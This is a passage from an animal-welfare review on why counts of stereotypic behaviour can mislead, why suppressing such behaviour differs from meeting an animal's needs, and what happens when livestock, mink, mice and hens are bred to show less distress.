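Finally, a particular form of repetitive behaviour may respond to only one problem. Male mink scrabble at the partition between their cages when other males live next door. Running wheels reduce their pacing but not their scrabbling, while removing the neighbours reduces the scrabbling. Someone who counts only pacing would miss mink whose main problem is having other males nearby.

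### Misleading increases

Repetitive behaviour can also increase when welfare has not got worse, although Mason and Kitchenham regard this as the less common error. Farmed mink with balls in their cages performed more pacing and similar behaviour than mink without them. Meagher and colleagues (2014) found the same with simple objects, but the objects had also made the mink more active overall. Once they corrected for this statistically, the increase in pacing disappeared. This mistake is the reverse of a false null. A farm that used raw counts might have removed the objects because they seemed to make the mink unhappy.

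The timing of a count also matters, because a single bout does not show how an animal feels at that moment. Many animals pace or sway when a meal is on its way, which should be a good moment for them. An unexpected extra meal makes hungry sows perform more repetitive behaviour, and drinking milk makes calves suck on objects, while drinking the same volume of water does not. The monkeys and mink in the review often stopped their repetitive behaviour when something alarmed them. The informative measures are whether an animal has developed the behaviour and how much of its time it spends on it over long periods.

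Repetitive behaviour is harder to interpret when it continues after an animal's conditions have improved. Greening and McBride, in *Stereotypies and other abnormal behavior in welfare assessment*, accept that the behaviour may indicate a poor environment when it first appears, but think the present environment is probably no longer the cause once the animal has performed it for a long time. Mason and Kitchenham consider this possible but warn against dismissing old stereotypies as mere habit. The supposed improvement may not have helped, because animals that have gone without something for years may no longer want it much. The behaviour may also reflect the animal's whole life and not just its current stage. *Ethological scars* (Mason, Coleman and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this from laboratory rhesus macaques, in which the number and severity of past and present bad experiences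 may predict repetitive behaviour.

These explanations lead to different judgements about the animal, but all of them cause problems for a scoring scheme. Suppose one zoo takes in an old circus bear that has paced for twenty years, and another refuses it. The first zoo gets a worse score because of the bear, even if the bear's life is much better there than it was before.

### Rewarding the absence of the behaviour

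Mason and Kitchenham summarise their findings in six rules of thumb. They offer these as working hypotheses because they did not search the literature systematically, and the papers they collected cover zoo, fur and laboratory animals much better than farm animals. The rules are for assessing welfare, and the review does not discuss what happens when someone pays for a low count of repetitive behaviour. The right-hand column of the table lists the likely consequences of paying for a low count.

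| Rule of thumb | If someone rewards a low count |
|---|---|
| 1. Where living conditions after birth cause the behaviour, they also cause prolonged distress, and more of the behaviour indicates more distress. | The rule justifies an inference from high counts, but the reward depends on low ones. |
| 2. The start and end of a bout do not track an animal's emotions from moment to moment. | A visit at a quiet hour improves the score. |
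| 3. The behaviour may help animals to cope a little but does not put their welfare right. It is no guide to which of several animals kept alike is worst off. | Selling the animals that perform it may leave the worst-off behind. |
| 4. Prolonged distress does not always produce or increase the behaviour. | Places where animals suffer without performing it qualify at once. |
| 5. Brains differ in how readily they produce it, so it should not be used to compare individuals, strains or species, or animals on certain drugs. | A change of strain or a drug can lower the count. |
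| 6. General activity raises and lowers it, so assessors should correct for activity. | Anything that keeps animals still lowers the count. |

Assessors can reduce some of these errors by recording how active the animals are, looking for hiding and slumped postures, and using other indicators of long-term distress alongside the count. But rewarding low counts encourages people to produce the result that is hardest to interpret.

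Suppose that a country has 100 zoo enclosures and that animals fare badly in 40 of them. Animals pace in 24 of those 40, and also in 6 of the 60 where they fare well, because some old animals have never lost the habit. An inspector who takes pacing as a sign of poor welfare would be right in 24 cases out of 30, or 80%. But animals would also be faring badly in 16 of the 70 enclosures without pacing, or 23%.

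A funder now pays for enclosures without pacing. Keepers have no new reason to change the 16 bad enclosures where the animals hide or sit still, since these already earn the money. Keepers properly improve 12 of the 24 bad enclosures with pacing. In the other 12, they end the pacing but leave the animals as badly off as before. The old animals in the good enclosures keep pacing.

The number of bad enclosures has fallen from 40 to 28, so the scheme has done some good. But 28 of the 94 enclosures without pacing (30%) are bad. Pacing used to be decent evidence of poor welfare, but now the only animals that pace are in six good enclosures, which don't earn the money. The number of enclosures with pacing has fallen from 30 to 6, so if the funder judges the scheme by pacing alone, it will see an improvement of 80%, although the number of bad enclosures has fallen by only 30%.

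The harm such a scheme does depends on the split between the two groups of 12. If only a better enclosure could end the pacing, all 24 animals would improve, but the scheme would still do nothing for the other 16. Mason and Latham recommended that keepers reduce stereotypies only by tackling the motivations behind them. They also recommended taking the behaviour seriously as a warning, without assuming that animals that do not perform it are well. A zoo could follow this advice by investigating whenever an animal starts to pace and checking the animals that do not pace just as often, without paying anyone for a low count.

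## Stopping the behaviour without meeting the need

A keeper paid for every enclosure without pacing can stop the pacing and leave the animal as badly off as before. Suppression like this removes a sign of poor welfare but not its cause, which is whatever feeling makes the animal struggle, pace or bite, such as pain, hunger or frustration. A plastic cone that stops a dog licking its stitches is suppression, because the wound itches as much as before. A painkiller after surgery is not, because it acts on the pain even though the wound remains.

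Suppression is sometimes worth doing, as with the cone. It can also make an animal worse off, either because the method hurts or because the animal loses a behaviour that gave it some relief. The hardest treatments to judge are those that clearly reduce a behaviour but may not reduce the feeling behind it.

### Electric currents that hold animals still

Cattle and sheep struggle when people dehorn, brand or castrate them. Electro-immobilization prevents the struggling by passing pulses of low-voltage current through the body, usually between electrodes near the head and tail, to keep the muscles contracted. The animal goes rigid but remains conscious. Some sellers of the devices have claimed that the current also relieves pain.

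*Electroanaesthesia or electroimmobilisation of calves, sheep and pigs by the Feenix Stockstill* (Lambooy, 1985) describes applying an immobilising electric current to 10 calves, 10 sheep and 9 pigs for 20 minutes. All 29 animals still closed an eye by reflex when it was touched, and 15 reacted to painful stimuli. Their pulse, temperature and cortisol, a stress hormone, rose, while those of untreated animals stayed constant. One pig's heart stopped. Lambooy concluded that the device mainly immobilised the animals and did not anaesthetise them. The lack of reaction in the other 14 is weak evidence of pain relief, because a current strong enough to lock an animal's muscles can also prevent it from reacting.

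An animal that cannot struggle during a treatment can still show afterwards whether it is willing to go back. In 1986 Rushen sent 36 castrated male sheep along a race, a narrow passage for moving livestock. Some were immobilised with an electric current, some stood in a restraining machine with or without the electrodes attached, and some ran straight through. All forms of restraint made the sheep slower and harder to push up the race on later runs, but the current had the largest effect. The electrodes alone did not explain this, since sheep that wore them without the current were less reluctant. A stronger current made the sheep harder to push and slower to recover their breathing, and the sheep that took longest to recover were the most reluctant to return.

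Rushen and Congdon (1986), in *Relative aversion of sheep to simulated shearing with and without electro-immobilisation*, tested whether the immobilising current makes another unpleasant treatment easier to bear. They handled some sheep as if to shear them, gave others the current, and did both to a third group. Running speed, which indicated the sheep's willingness to return, fell most in the third group. If the current had made the handling less unpleasant, that group should have been more willing to return than the first. Because the experimenters removed no wool and did nothing painful, this is evidence about the stress of handling more than about pain.

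Cows responded similarly. *Humaneness of an electro-immobilization unit for cattle* (Pascoe, 1986) tested 20 cows in a set of stocks. The cows were divided into groups that received a high current, a low current, an injection of salt water or nothing, and each cow went through its treatment ten times. The cows in both current groups became more reluctant to enter the stocks, and their hearts beat faster before the current came on. Pascoe judged the current more unpleasant than an injection.

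It is less clear how unpleasant the current is. In a further experiment, Rushen and Congdon (1986) let 12 sheep choose repeatedly between a minute or less of the current and a similar period of real shearing. The sheep chose shearing 90 times and the current 54 times. Three sheep chose each equally often, and the other nine chose shearing more often. Shearing is one of the more stressful routine treatments for sheep, so a current they like no better is a poor way to calm them. But the experimenters used a low current and warned against concluding too much from the small difference. *Electro immobilisation in livestock* (Grobler, 2019), a summary of a systematic review, reports biases in the research and inconsistent results for hormones such as adrenaline.

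The evidence is good enough, though, to reject stillness as a sign of comfort. A 2008 literature review by the American Veterinary Medical Association concluded that nobody should treat the method as pain relief. The Australian Veterinary Association, which opposes it except in limited circumstances with beef cattle, adds that operators may have less reason to give a painkiller if the animal is still. Suppressing movement would then increase the animal's pain indirectly. England and Ireland ban the practice, according to Grobler. New Zealand's animal welfare advisory committee proposed a ban in a consultation that closed in July 2025 (Ministry for Primary Industries, *Proposed changes to the code of welfare for sheep and beef cattle*).

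P. I. Hynd was more hopeful in *Electro-analgesia for sheep husbandry practices* (2017), arguing that a different kind of current, similar to one people use for chronic pain, could relieve pain in sheep and that combining it with immobilization would have advantages. The Australian association considers the evidence for pain relief from such currents equivocal. A test of the combination would need evidence of pain relief other than how still the sheep were.

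### Collars for horses that crib-bite

A horse that crib-bites grips a fence or stable door with its front teeth, leans back and arches its neck, often grunting as it takes in air. Owners may want to stop this because it wears down the teeth, may be linked to colic, and leads many yards to refuse such horses in the unproven belief that others will copy them. *Causal Factors of Oral versus Locomotor Stereotypy in the Horse* (Roberts, Hemmings and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that horses with repetitive behaviours lose 37% of their monetary value, and that 74% of the riding schools and the racing and competition yards in one survey tried to prevent the behaviour physically. The usual device is a collar that makes arching the neck uncomfortable or difficult.

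If crib-biting meets a need, the urge to do it should build up while a horse wears the collar. *The effect of short-term prevention on the subsequent rate of crib-biting* (McGreevy and Nicol, 1998) reports an experiment in which eight horses wore collars for 24 hours, which stopped the behaviour in six. On the day after the collars came off, the horses crib-bit more than they had before and more than horses that had not worn collars, which the paper calls a post-inhibitory rebound. It rules out increased hunger and the renewed novelty of the bar as explanations, and suggests that the motivation to crib-bite rose while the horses could not do it.

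The evidence on stress is less consistent. McGreevy and Nicol (1998), in *Physiological and behavioral consequences associated with short-term prevention of crib-biting in horses*, compared six crib-biters with six other horses. The crib-biters generally had higher cortisol, but it did not rise significantly when they could not crib-bite, so McGreevy and Nicol doubted that the behaviour reduces stress. It may help digestion instead. Horses that could not crib-bite ate more, and when they could neither crib-bite nor eat, the movements of their upper gut slowed markedly.

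*The putative welfare-reducing effects of preventing equine stereotypic behaviour* (McBride and Cuddeford, 2001) reports that cortisol rose when horses wore a strap to prevent crib-biting. In four crib-biting horses, an 11-hour session with the strap cut the behaviour from about 80 bites an hour to about 3, and average cortisol rose from 33.8 to 48.7 nanograms per millilitre. But in four horses that did not crib-bite, cortisol rose from 18.5 to 34.0, almost the same increase. The strap therefore seems to be stressful in itself, and the experiment provides no evidence that losing the behaviour added to the stress. The same study tested a barred stable door meant to stop horses weaving (swaying from side to side with the head and forelegs). The bars roughly doubled cortisol in the horses that did not weave, and did not significantly reduce weaving in the three that did. Horses often step back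 from such a door and weave inside the stable.

A later trial, *Efficacy and effects of various anti-crib devices on behaviour and physiology* (Albright, Witte and colleagues, 2016), was more favourable to the devices. Eight crib-biting horses wore two kinds of collar and a muzzle, each for a week, with a week's break between devices. All three devices reduced crib-biting, cortisol did not rise, and crib-biting did not rebound on the first day without a device. The motivation that builds up in a day may fade within a week, or these devices may have been more comfortable. With eight horses in each trial, the difference could also be due to chance.

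*The physiological consequences of crib-biting in horses* (2015) provides indirect evidence from a larger group. In its experiment, 22 crib-biters and 21 other horses received an injection of ACTH, the hormone that makes the body release cortisol. Over the next three hours, crib-biters that did not perform the behaviour had significantly more cortisol in their saliva than the other horses (6.44 against 4.76 nanograms per millilitre). Crib-biters that did perform it had 5.58, which was not significantly above the other horses. The paper concludes that crib-biting helps horses cope and that preventing it could be inappropriate. This goes further than the evidence, because no horse was prevented from crib-biting, and those that chose not to may have differed from the rest in other ways. The claim about coping also depends on a difference between the two groups of crib-biters. Showing that only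 one of them differed significantly from the other horses does not establish that difference.

Hildebrand and Zaleśny (2025), in *Do stereotypies help or harm?*, found similar conflicts across studies of cortisol and abnormal behaviour, with studies of horses on both sides. On present evidence, a well-fitted collar may not distress a horse much. But a collar that causes no distress would still only suppress the behaviour, because it gives the horse nothing it lacked before. Albright and colleagues, whose results favour the devices most, also recommend improving the horses' conditions and looking for ways to reduce their motivation to crib-bite.

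### Trimmed beaks and dim light

Hens in large flocks sometimes peck at and pull out each other's feathers. A common explanation is that they peck each other instead of pecking the ground for food. Farmers often trim the tips of the hens' beaks, which makes the pecks less damaging, or keep the lights low, which makes the hens less active and the feathers harder to see.

Both methods are suppression for the bird that pecks, since neither gives her anywhere to forage. For the bird that loses her feathers, they bring a real benefit, because a peck from a blunt beak does less harm. Feather loss is evidence of what one hen lacks and a cause of another hen's pain, and trimming deals only with the second. The hens also pay for it. Trimming cuts living tissue, and birds in dim light spend their days in a gloomy shed where workers find it harder to notice injuries. (Docking pigs' tails to prevent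 tail-biting involves a similar trade.)

A farm that records only feather loss will overrate beak trimming as a remedy for frustration, because a hen with a blunt beak does less damage but can still peck as often as before. Counting pecks would work better for trimmed flocks, but it would be less useful in dim light, where a drop in pecking could simply mean that the birds are inactive. Providing litter to scratch and peck in addresses the likely cause directly. But farmers who stop trimming before they have the pecking under control put the pecked birds at risk, so trimming may still be kinder for a particular flock, even though it leaves the need unmet.

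### Full stomachs and hungry sows

A pregnant sow who ate as much as she liked would become fat and have trouble giving birth, so farmers limit her food. The ration covers her needs for health and pregnancy, but she finishes it within minutes and still wants to eat. *Welfare of pigs on farm* (European Food Safety Authority, 2022) cites a finding that such a diet supplied 44.1% of what sows wanted to eat, down from 60% in the early 1990s. Many restricted sows chew with nothing in their mouths, or lick and root at the floor and feeder.

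Farmers can give a sow the same energy in a bulkier meal by adding fibre, for example from straw or beet pulp. *The Role of Dietary Fiber in Improving Pig Welfare* (2023) recommends more than 13% crude fibre to minimise repetitive behaviour, including plenty of fibre that gut microbes can ferment. It also calls for more research into why such diets work.

Why fibre reduces empty chewing matters for the sow's welfare. Fibre may make her feel fuller. *The role of dietary fibre in pig production* (2018) describes how this could happen. Bulky food stretches the gut and leaves the stomach more slowly, the gut releases hormones that reduce appetite, and microbes in the lower gut turn fibre into fatty acids that supply energy long after the meal. But empty chewing may also fall because she spends longer chewing food, or because a heavy meal makes her lie down. In those cases she could be as hungry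 as before for most of the day. A bulky ration that keeps her weight steady still gives her much less energy than she would choose to eat.

According to the 2018 review, high-fibre diets reduced repetitive behaviour and activity after meals in some studies, but others found no effect on repetitive behaviour, cortisol or the motivation to eat. The kind of fibre also seems to matter. *Effects of Dietary Fiber Sources during Gestation on Stress Status, Abnormal Behaviors* (2020) reports that one fibre diet left repetitive behaviour unchanged but sows stood less, which the paper treats as a sign that they felt fuller. They may have, and the trial also reported lower stress. But a sow may also lie down because she has a heavy gut or has given up looking for food, so inactivity alone is not reliable evidence that she is less hungry. It is also one of the main sources of false nulls in counts of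 repetitive behaviour.

Testing how hard a sow will work for food is more informative. In the usual test, she presses a panel for small amounts of food, and the number of presses required goes up until she stops. *Risk Factors for Chronic Stress in Sows Housed in Groups* (2022) cites tests of this kind in which pigs on restricted rations worked hard for extra food. The review concludes that high-fibre diets reduce the motivation to keep eating.

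The timing of such a test affects the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sows on an ordinary ration will make 60 presses for a mouthful of food one hour after their meal and 80 presses twenty hours after it. On a bulky ration with the same energy, they make 15 and 75. A researcher who tested only at one hour would conclude that fibre had removed most of the hunger, while one who tested only at twenty hours would conclude that it had barely reduced it. Both would be right about the hour they tested, but for a sow that eats once a day, the duration of the relief matters most.

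D'Eath and colleagues stressed the longer term in 2009. The European authority reports that they drew on poultry research in which months of restricted feeding raised the motivation to eat far more than a short fast did. The same question arises for broiler breeders, the parents of chickens raised for meat. These birds inherit the appetite of fast-growing birds and would become unhealthily heavy if farmers let them eat freely. A bulky feed can keep them busy for longer, and they may then spend less time pecking at empty feeders and other objects. But that alone would not show that they were less hungry. For sows, the evidence most likely means that suitable fibre relieves hunger for some hours after a meal. The drop in chewing with an empty mouth probably overstates how much the fibre reduces hunger over a whole day.

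### Drugs that reduce pacing

Fluoxetine, the antidepressant best known as Prozac, reduced pacing in a captive polar bear. Doctors prescribe it for both depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder, so it could have worked in at least two ways. The bear may have felt better and had less reason to pace, or the drug may have made it easier to stop a habitual action without changing the bear's mood. As with the sows, the change in behaviour would look the same either way.

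Mason and Kitchenham use drugs as one test of whether repetitive behaviour reflects mood. If a drug that improves mood also reduces the behaviour, this supports the idea that low mood was causing it. They find such evidence persuasive only when researchers have good grounds for knowing how the drug affects an animal's feelings, either because it acts the same way in people or because animals seek it out or avoid it. Fluoxetine partly meets the first condition, but it is also used to treat compulsions, so it could reduce the behaviour without improving mood. Results from one bear also cannot show how other bears would respond.

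A third possibility is that a drug simply makes the animal drowsy. McBride and Cuddeford gave horses naloxone, which blocks the body's own opioids, and crib-biting fell by 84%. But the crib-biters also spent 20% of their time resting, up from 5%, and McBride and Cuddeford suspected that the drug had sedated them. The fall may therefore not show that the horses had been crib-biting for an opioid reward.

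Researchers could separate mood from control by testing each directly. To test control, they can teach an animal that food is always on the left, then move the food to the right and count how often the animal keeps going left. To test mood, they can use a judgement test, in which the animal learns that a bucket in one corner holds food and a bucket in the opposite corner is empty, then finds a bucket halfway between them. Animals in a better mood tend to approach the middle bucket more readily, as if they expected food. If a bear on fluoxetine switched sides faster but approached the middle bucket no sooner, the drug would probably have changed the bear's control but not its mood.

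If the drug did improve the bear's mood, giving the drug would not be suppression, even though the enclosure had not changed. On the definition used here, the bear's welfare would rise for as long as the drug worked, though people who value natural living might still object that a medicated bear in a bare enclosure is not living well. The zoo would also lose one sign that the enclosure needed improving, and the bear might start pacing again if the treatment stopped.

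### Tests that separate relief from suppression

None of these tests is decisive alone, but they tend to fail in different ways.

| Test | Result that points to suppression | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Release the animal and count the behaviour | It does more than before | The urge may fade over a long restraint although the cause remains |
| Let it work for what it lacks | It works as hard as an untreated animal | A drowsy or bloated animal may work less for any reward |
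| Let it choose between the treatment and an alternative | It avoids the treatment | Both options may be bad, and animals may not foresee later effects |
| Test how it judges an unclear signal | It expects no more good outcomes than before | Hunger or tiredness can change how readily it approaches food |

Rebound is most useful as a test for devices, because an experimenter can remove them in a moment. *Living the good life?*, a 2024 systematic review of horse behaviour, describes an example outside crib-biting, in which ten minutes in a tight noseband raised horses' heart rates. When the experimenters undid the noseband, the horses yawned, licked and swallowed. A trainer who saw only the closed mouth might have thought the horse was calm. A diet has no equivalent moment of release, so willingness to work is a more useful test. For a drug, researchers should first use an unrelated reward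 to check that the animal has not become sluggish.

### Treatments that meet the need

Wild horses spend 16 to 18 hours a day chewing, according to Roberts and colleagues, and produce 35 to 40 litres of alkaline saliva. Many stabled horses eat cereal feeds that take little chewing, so they produce less saliva and their stomachs become more acid. Crib-biters have more stomach ulcers than other horses, and crib-biting produces some saliva, so one hypothesis is that horses crib-bite to soothe their stomachs. In several studies, antacids in the feed reduced crib-biting, and one study also found a healthier stomach lining. This is better evidence than a collar could provide, because a likely cause improved along with the behaviour. But the antacid powder may have made the feed less tasty, so that the horses ate more slowly and produced more saliva.

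Dividing the same feed into more meals also reduced crib-biting, but in the same study it increased weaving, which horses often do while waiting for food. Nearby horses that kept their usual mealtimes also weaved more when they saw the others being fed. A yard that counted only crib-biting would have recorded the change as a success despite the increase in weaving.

Weaving also seems to be related to isolation. Horses weaved less when they could see other horses from their stables, and also when they had a mirror or even a poster of a horse on the wall. A poster may give a lonely horse some comfort, or it may just be something new to look at, but it cannot groom the horse or stand beside it. Researchers could learn more by leaving the poster up for months, or by letting horses choose between a stable with a poster and one with a neighbour. The case for real company is stronger, because a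 separate study found that horses with more social contact responded more optimistically in a judgement test.

Repetitive behaviour can continue after an animal's conditions improve. An old horse that crib-bites may feel much better once it has hay all day and a companion, but still grip the fence every evening. If a buyer or an inspector judges treatments by the number of bites, an anti-cribbing collar will look like the better one.

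## Breeding animals that show less distress

An anti-cribbing collar works on one horse at a time, but a breeder could try to produce foals that never crib-bite. Such breeding is often feasible because many behavioural traits in farm animals are about as heritable as the traits breeders already select for, with heritabilities of around 0.1 to 0.4. In *Breeding for behavioural change in farm animals*, D'Eath, Conington and colleagues (2010) think such breeding could improve both welfare and production. They also describe two kinds of animal it might produce by mistake, "zombies" and "stoics".

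### Zombies and stoics

A zombie is an animal that has become extremely inactive or hardly reacts to anything around it. Breeders could produce zombies even by selecting against a single behaviour, because the same genes can affect several. For example, pigs that inherit a tendency to fight less when farmers mix them with unfamiliar pigs also react less to being weighed. A stoic is an animal that still has the bad feelings that used to accompany the unwanted behaviour, but no longer shows them.

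D'Eath and colleagues worry more about stoics than about zombies. A stoic suffers more than it shows, so its owner sees no reason to help it. They lean towards the view that a zombie, which has few desires, is not badly off if it gets what it wants, though they accept that others see its life as impoverished.

They compare the problem to breeding sheep that can live with parasites. A resistant sheep does not become infected, while a resilient one becomes infected but still grows well. A breeder who only weighs the sheep cannot tell them apart, although the resistant sheep is surely better off. The same ambiguity affects a popular breeding goal, the "robust" animal. *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock* (Rauw and Gomez-Raya, 2015) cites a definition of robustness as high production combined with resilience to stressors. A cow whose milk yield hardly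 drops in a heatwave would count as robust whether the heat bothers her less than it bothers other cows or just as much.

D'Eath and colleagues recommend guarding against zombies by recording a variety of behaviours and working out how they are genetically related. To guard against stoics, they recommend examining the source of the problem directly. A breeder who wants sound cows should look at their feet as well as their gait, since selection on gait alone might produce cows that walk evenly on bad feet. Breeders should also keep checking that a convenient measure still has the same genetic relation to the trait they want. For instance, pigs may have few skin wounds after a fight because their teeth are blunt, not because they are less aggressive.

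D'Eath and colleagues are troubled by cases where there is no body part, such as a foot, to examine. In the 1980s, Mills and co-workers bred chickens that paced less before laying. Georgia Mason and others later argued that this probably improved welfare, because pacing reflected how strongly a hen wanted to find a nest, and the breeding had reduced that desire. Appleby and Hughes had objected in 1991 that nobody had established whether the hens that paced less were less frustrated without a nest.

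One proposed solution is to let pigs learn a task that changes their surroundings, and to breed from those least motivated to do it. Willingness to work is a useful test of whether a treatment has met a need, but it is less reliable for choosing which pigs to breed. D'Eath and colleagues point out that pigs that work little might be satisfied, but might also be stoical, apathetic or slow to learn the task. Breeding from all of them would gradually make the test a worse measure of whether pigs' needs are met.

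### Mink bred for less repetitive behaviour

By 2010, Danish fur farms were breeding against fur chewing, in which mink chew their own coats and leave bald patches, and Dutch farms were breeding against stereotypic behaviour and tail-biting. *Stereotypic behaviour in farm mink (Neovison vison) can be reduced by selection* (Hansen, Jeppesen and Berg, 2010) estimated the heritability of stereotypic behaviour at about 0.3, based on observations of 1,484 adult females, and confirmed that breeders could increase or reduce the behaviour.

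The best evidence on what else changes when animals are bred to show less distress comes from mink. In *Selection against stereotypic behaviour may have contradictory consequences for the welfare*, Svendsen, Hansen and colleagues compared 132 mink from a line bred for little stereotypic behaviour with 139 from a line bred for a lot. The low line had less of cortisol's breakdown products in their droppings, which suggests less stress. If the breeding had only hidden the mink's distress, this difference should not have appeared. However, the low line was also less active, and physical exertion can raise cortisol, so some of the difference may reflect how much the mink moved.

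Other studies conflict with the hormone result. D'Eath and colleagues note that mink with a lot of stereotypic behaviour often have weaker hormonal stress responses than those with little. But most such findings come from comparing animals kept in the same conditions, and stereotypic behaviour is a poor guide to which of those animals is worst off.

The evidence that mink with little stereotypic behaviour are more fearful is mixed. D'Eath and colleagues cite Svendsen's study as showing that low stereotypy went with high fear of humans, but Svendsen and colleagues found no clear difference in temperament between the high- and low-stereotypy lines. Within the high line, mink that performed more stereotypic behaviour were more often confident, and earlier studies had found that fearful animals were more common among mink that performed little. Mason and Kitchenham cite two other studies that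 found no such relation.

The lines in Svendsen's study bred equally well, but Mason and Kitchenham cite other work in which mink from lines with more stereotypic behaviour were more fertile, had larger litters and lost fewer young. Body weight may be part of the explanation. Hansen and colleagues found that genes for heavier mink tended to be linked to less stereotypic behaviour and smaller litters. If so, a farmer who bred only for larger mink would get less stereotypic behaviour without watching for it, and perhaps smaller litters.

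The low line was probably somewhat less stressed, but this conclusion depends heavily on measurements of one hormone. The mink had become less active without obvious harm to their growth or reproduction, so they were not clearly zombies. To find out whether they were stoics, researchers would need to test how motivated both lines are to get something mink want, such as access to water or a running wheel, and check that the low line was not just slower at everything.

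### Mice bred to stop flipping

Captive deer mice often do repeated back-flips off the wire lids of their cages. In *Evolution of Peromyscus leucopus Mice in Response to a Captive Environment*, Lacy, Alaks and Walsh (2013) expected back-flipping and gnawing at the bars to be signs that mice were coping badly with captivity. They caught wild mice in Illinois and used 20 of them to found six populations, each with 20 breeding pairs per generation. In two populations, they bred from the mice that flipped and gnawed least. In another two, they paired mice at random, and in the last two, they chose pairs to preserve genetic diversity.

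The researchers scored each mouse by filming it alone at night and adding up the seconds it spent flipping or gnawing in two five-minute periods. Flipping had almost disappeared from the selected populations by the sixth generation. In the other four populations, it increased two- to threefold by the eighth generation, although nobody was selecting for it.

One of the two selected mouse populations died out in the ninth generation. In the other, the total weight of young that each pair raised fell by 29% over 18 generations, while it rose by about 70% in three of the four unselected populations. Within each population, mothers that flipped more also raised more young, with each pair's total rising by about 4.6 grams for every extra minute of flipping in the ten minutes of film. The selection had apparently removed some of the mice best suited to breeding in cages.

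Inbreeding is unlikely to explain the whole failure of the population that died out. That population became inbred unusually fast because it had fewer and fewer mice to breed from, but the two randomly bred populations eventually became slightly more inbred and still reproduced better than the first captive generation. Chance is harder to rule out because there were only two selected populations. When Lacy and colleagues compared trends between breeding methods, allowing for differences between populations bred by the same method, the share of pairs that bred was the only measure of reproduction that differed significantly.

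The experiment also cannot show how the mice felt. Breeding success measures functioning, and a mouse could raise many young in a cage it hated. Lacy and colleagues did not know whether flipping benefited the mice or whether healthy, active mice simply flipped more. Mason and Kitchenham add that the mice bred for low flipping seemed inactive and overweight, but their source is a personal communication from Lacy, not a published measurement. Inactive, overweight mice that are reluctant to breed fit the description of zombies fairly well, but they could equally be stoics, because inactivity is a common response to bad conditions.

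### Cattle bred to be docile

A frightened bull can kill the person handling it, so cattle breeders have a strong reason to select for docility. By 2009, societies for the Limousin, a beef breed, had made docility a selection criterion in Ireland and Australia and were about to do so in Britain. In the Irish test, a handler tries to move an animal into one corner of a pen and hold it there, and the animal gets a score from 1 (aggressive) to 10 (docile). British dairy farmers rate how nervous or quiet each cow is at milking. Others measure flight speed, or how fast an animal leaves the crush (a narrow stall that holds it still for treatment).

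All three measures are clearly useful to people who work with cattle, but they are less satisfactory as indicators of fear. An animal may stay in the corner of a pen because it is calm or because it is too frightened to move. D'Eath and colleagues warn that an animal may leave the crush slowly because it is lame rather than calm. Scores can also differ between farms because each farm often has its own scorer and few people check one scorer against another.

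Duncan and Filshie (1980) fitted hens with heart-rate transmitters and startled them. Hens from a flighty strain panicked and tried to escape, but their heart rates returned to normal sooner than those of hens from a more docile strain. Muir and Craig took this to imply that the docile hens may have been too frightened to move. Some wild penguins also barely react when a person approaches, yet their heart rates stay high for a long time. A breeder who chose the quieter animals could therefore end up with the more frightened ones.

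D'Eath and colleagues describe how breeders score cattle, but not what happened to the animals' heart rates, stress hormones or willingness to approach people as docility improved. Those measures would show whether selection had reduced the cattle's fear. The cattle might still benefit, because people may shout at a docile cow less and use less force on her. That would improve her life even if she had not inherited less fear.

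### Hens selected as families

The strongest evidence that breeding can improve animal welfare comes from laying hens that peck each other to death. Breeding from the hens that live longest can make the problem worse, because a hen may survive by attacking the others.

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain how to count both effects. A hen's genes affect her own survival and that of every other hen in her cage. In a cage of *n* hens, her total breeding value is:

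total breeding value = effect on her own survival + (*n* − 1) × effect on each cagemate's survival

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hen in a cage of five has genes that add 20 days to her own life but take 10 days from each of her four cagemates. The net effect on the cage is 20 − 40 = −20 days. Another hen's genes take 5 days from her own life but add 5 days to each cagemate's, for a net effect of −5 + 20 = +15 days. A breeder who selected only for individual survival would choose the first hen, and survival in the flock could fall.

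William Muir selected quail for body weight over six generations. Weight rose and deaths fell slightly when he took account of each bird's effect on the others, but when he ignored those effects, weight did not improve and deaths increased.

Breeders can use this approach without watching for pecking. Muir housed hens with the same father together in cages of nine, left their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected each whole family according to its survival and egg production. Families whose hens pecked each other did badly, so their members did not become parents. Mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens housed alone, where no other hen could peck them.

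Conditions may have changed between those generations, but a comparison within the seventh avoids this problem. The selected hens, an unselected line and a commercial line all lived in group cages, and the selected hens had significantly better plumage. They weighed about the same as the others, so there was no sign that they had survived by being stunted. However, the researchers had to let many hens die to find the families whose members did not kill each other.

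A Dutch programme tested whether a similar method could work in a commercial company. The company kept the possible parents in individual cages, where it could record their eggs, and judged them by how long their relatives survived in family groups. *Breeding amiable animals?* (Rodenburg, Bijma and colleagues, 2010) reports that 20% of the selected hens died in the first generation, compared with 30% of an unselected control line. Later results were less consistent. The table shows how many days hens bred for long or short survival lived compared with controls.

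| Generation | Bred for long survival | Bred for short survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +13 | −16 |
| 5 | −12 | −40 |
| 6 | +19 | −7 |

The hens bred for long survival outlived those bred for short survival by 26 to 29 days in all three generations, but in the fifth generation the long-survival hens died sooner than the controls. Ellen and colleagues note that deaths from pecking are very sensitive to crowding, light and climate, and the hens lived at different sites over the years. The company also had to choose parents before it knew much about how long their relatives would live, which weakened the selection.

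The evidence on fear is more consistent than the evidence on survival. In the second generation, the selected hens showed less fear-related behaviour than the line they came from. Researchers confirmed this in the fourth generation, in both adults and birds too young for cannibalism to have started. The young birds matter because adults might be less afraid only because other hens are not attacking them. The selected hens also had a weaker stress response when restrained and fewer wounds on their combs and toes. Their blood and brains differed in chemical messengers that researchers have linked to feather pecking.

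These results make it unlikely that the breeding only hid the hens' distress. Deaths can be counted even if hens hide their fear, and a hen with fewer wounds has probably been in less pain. The measures that nobody selected on, including fear, stress and plumage, also changed as one would expect if the hens were better off. But the results do not show that the hens were content. A hen with little urge to peck others may still want litter to scratch in, and a farmer might use calmer hens as a reason to crowd more of them into a shed.

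Selecting for or against feather pecking itself has had less consistent effects. Mason and Kitchenham cite studies in which hens from high-pecking lines had higher stress hormones and heart rates after handling than hens from low-pecking lines. In another study they cite, the high-pecking hens had the weaker hormonal response to restraint. The lines came from different breeding programmes, so the genes behind the pecking may differ.

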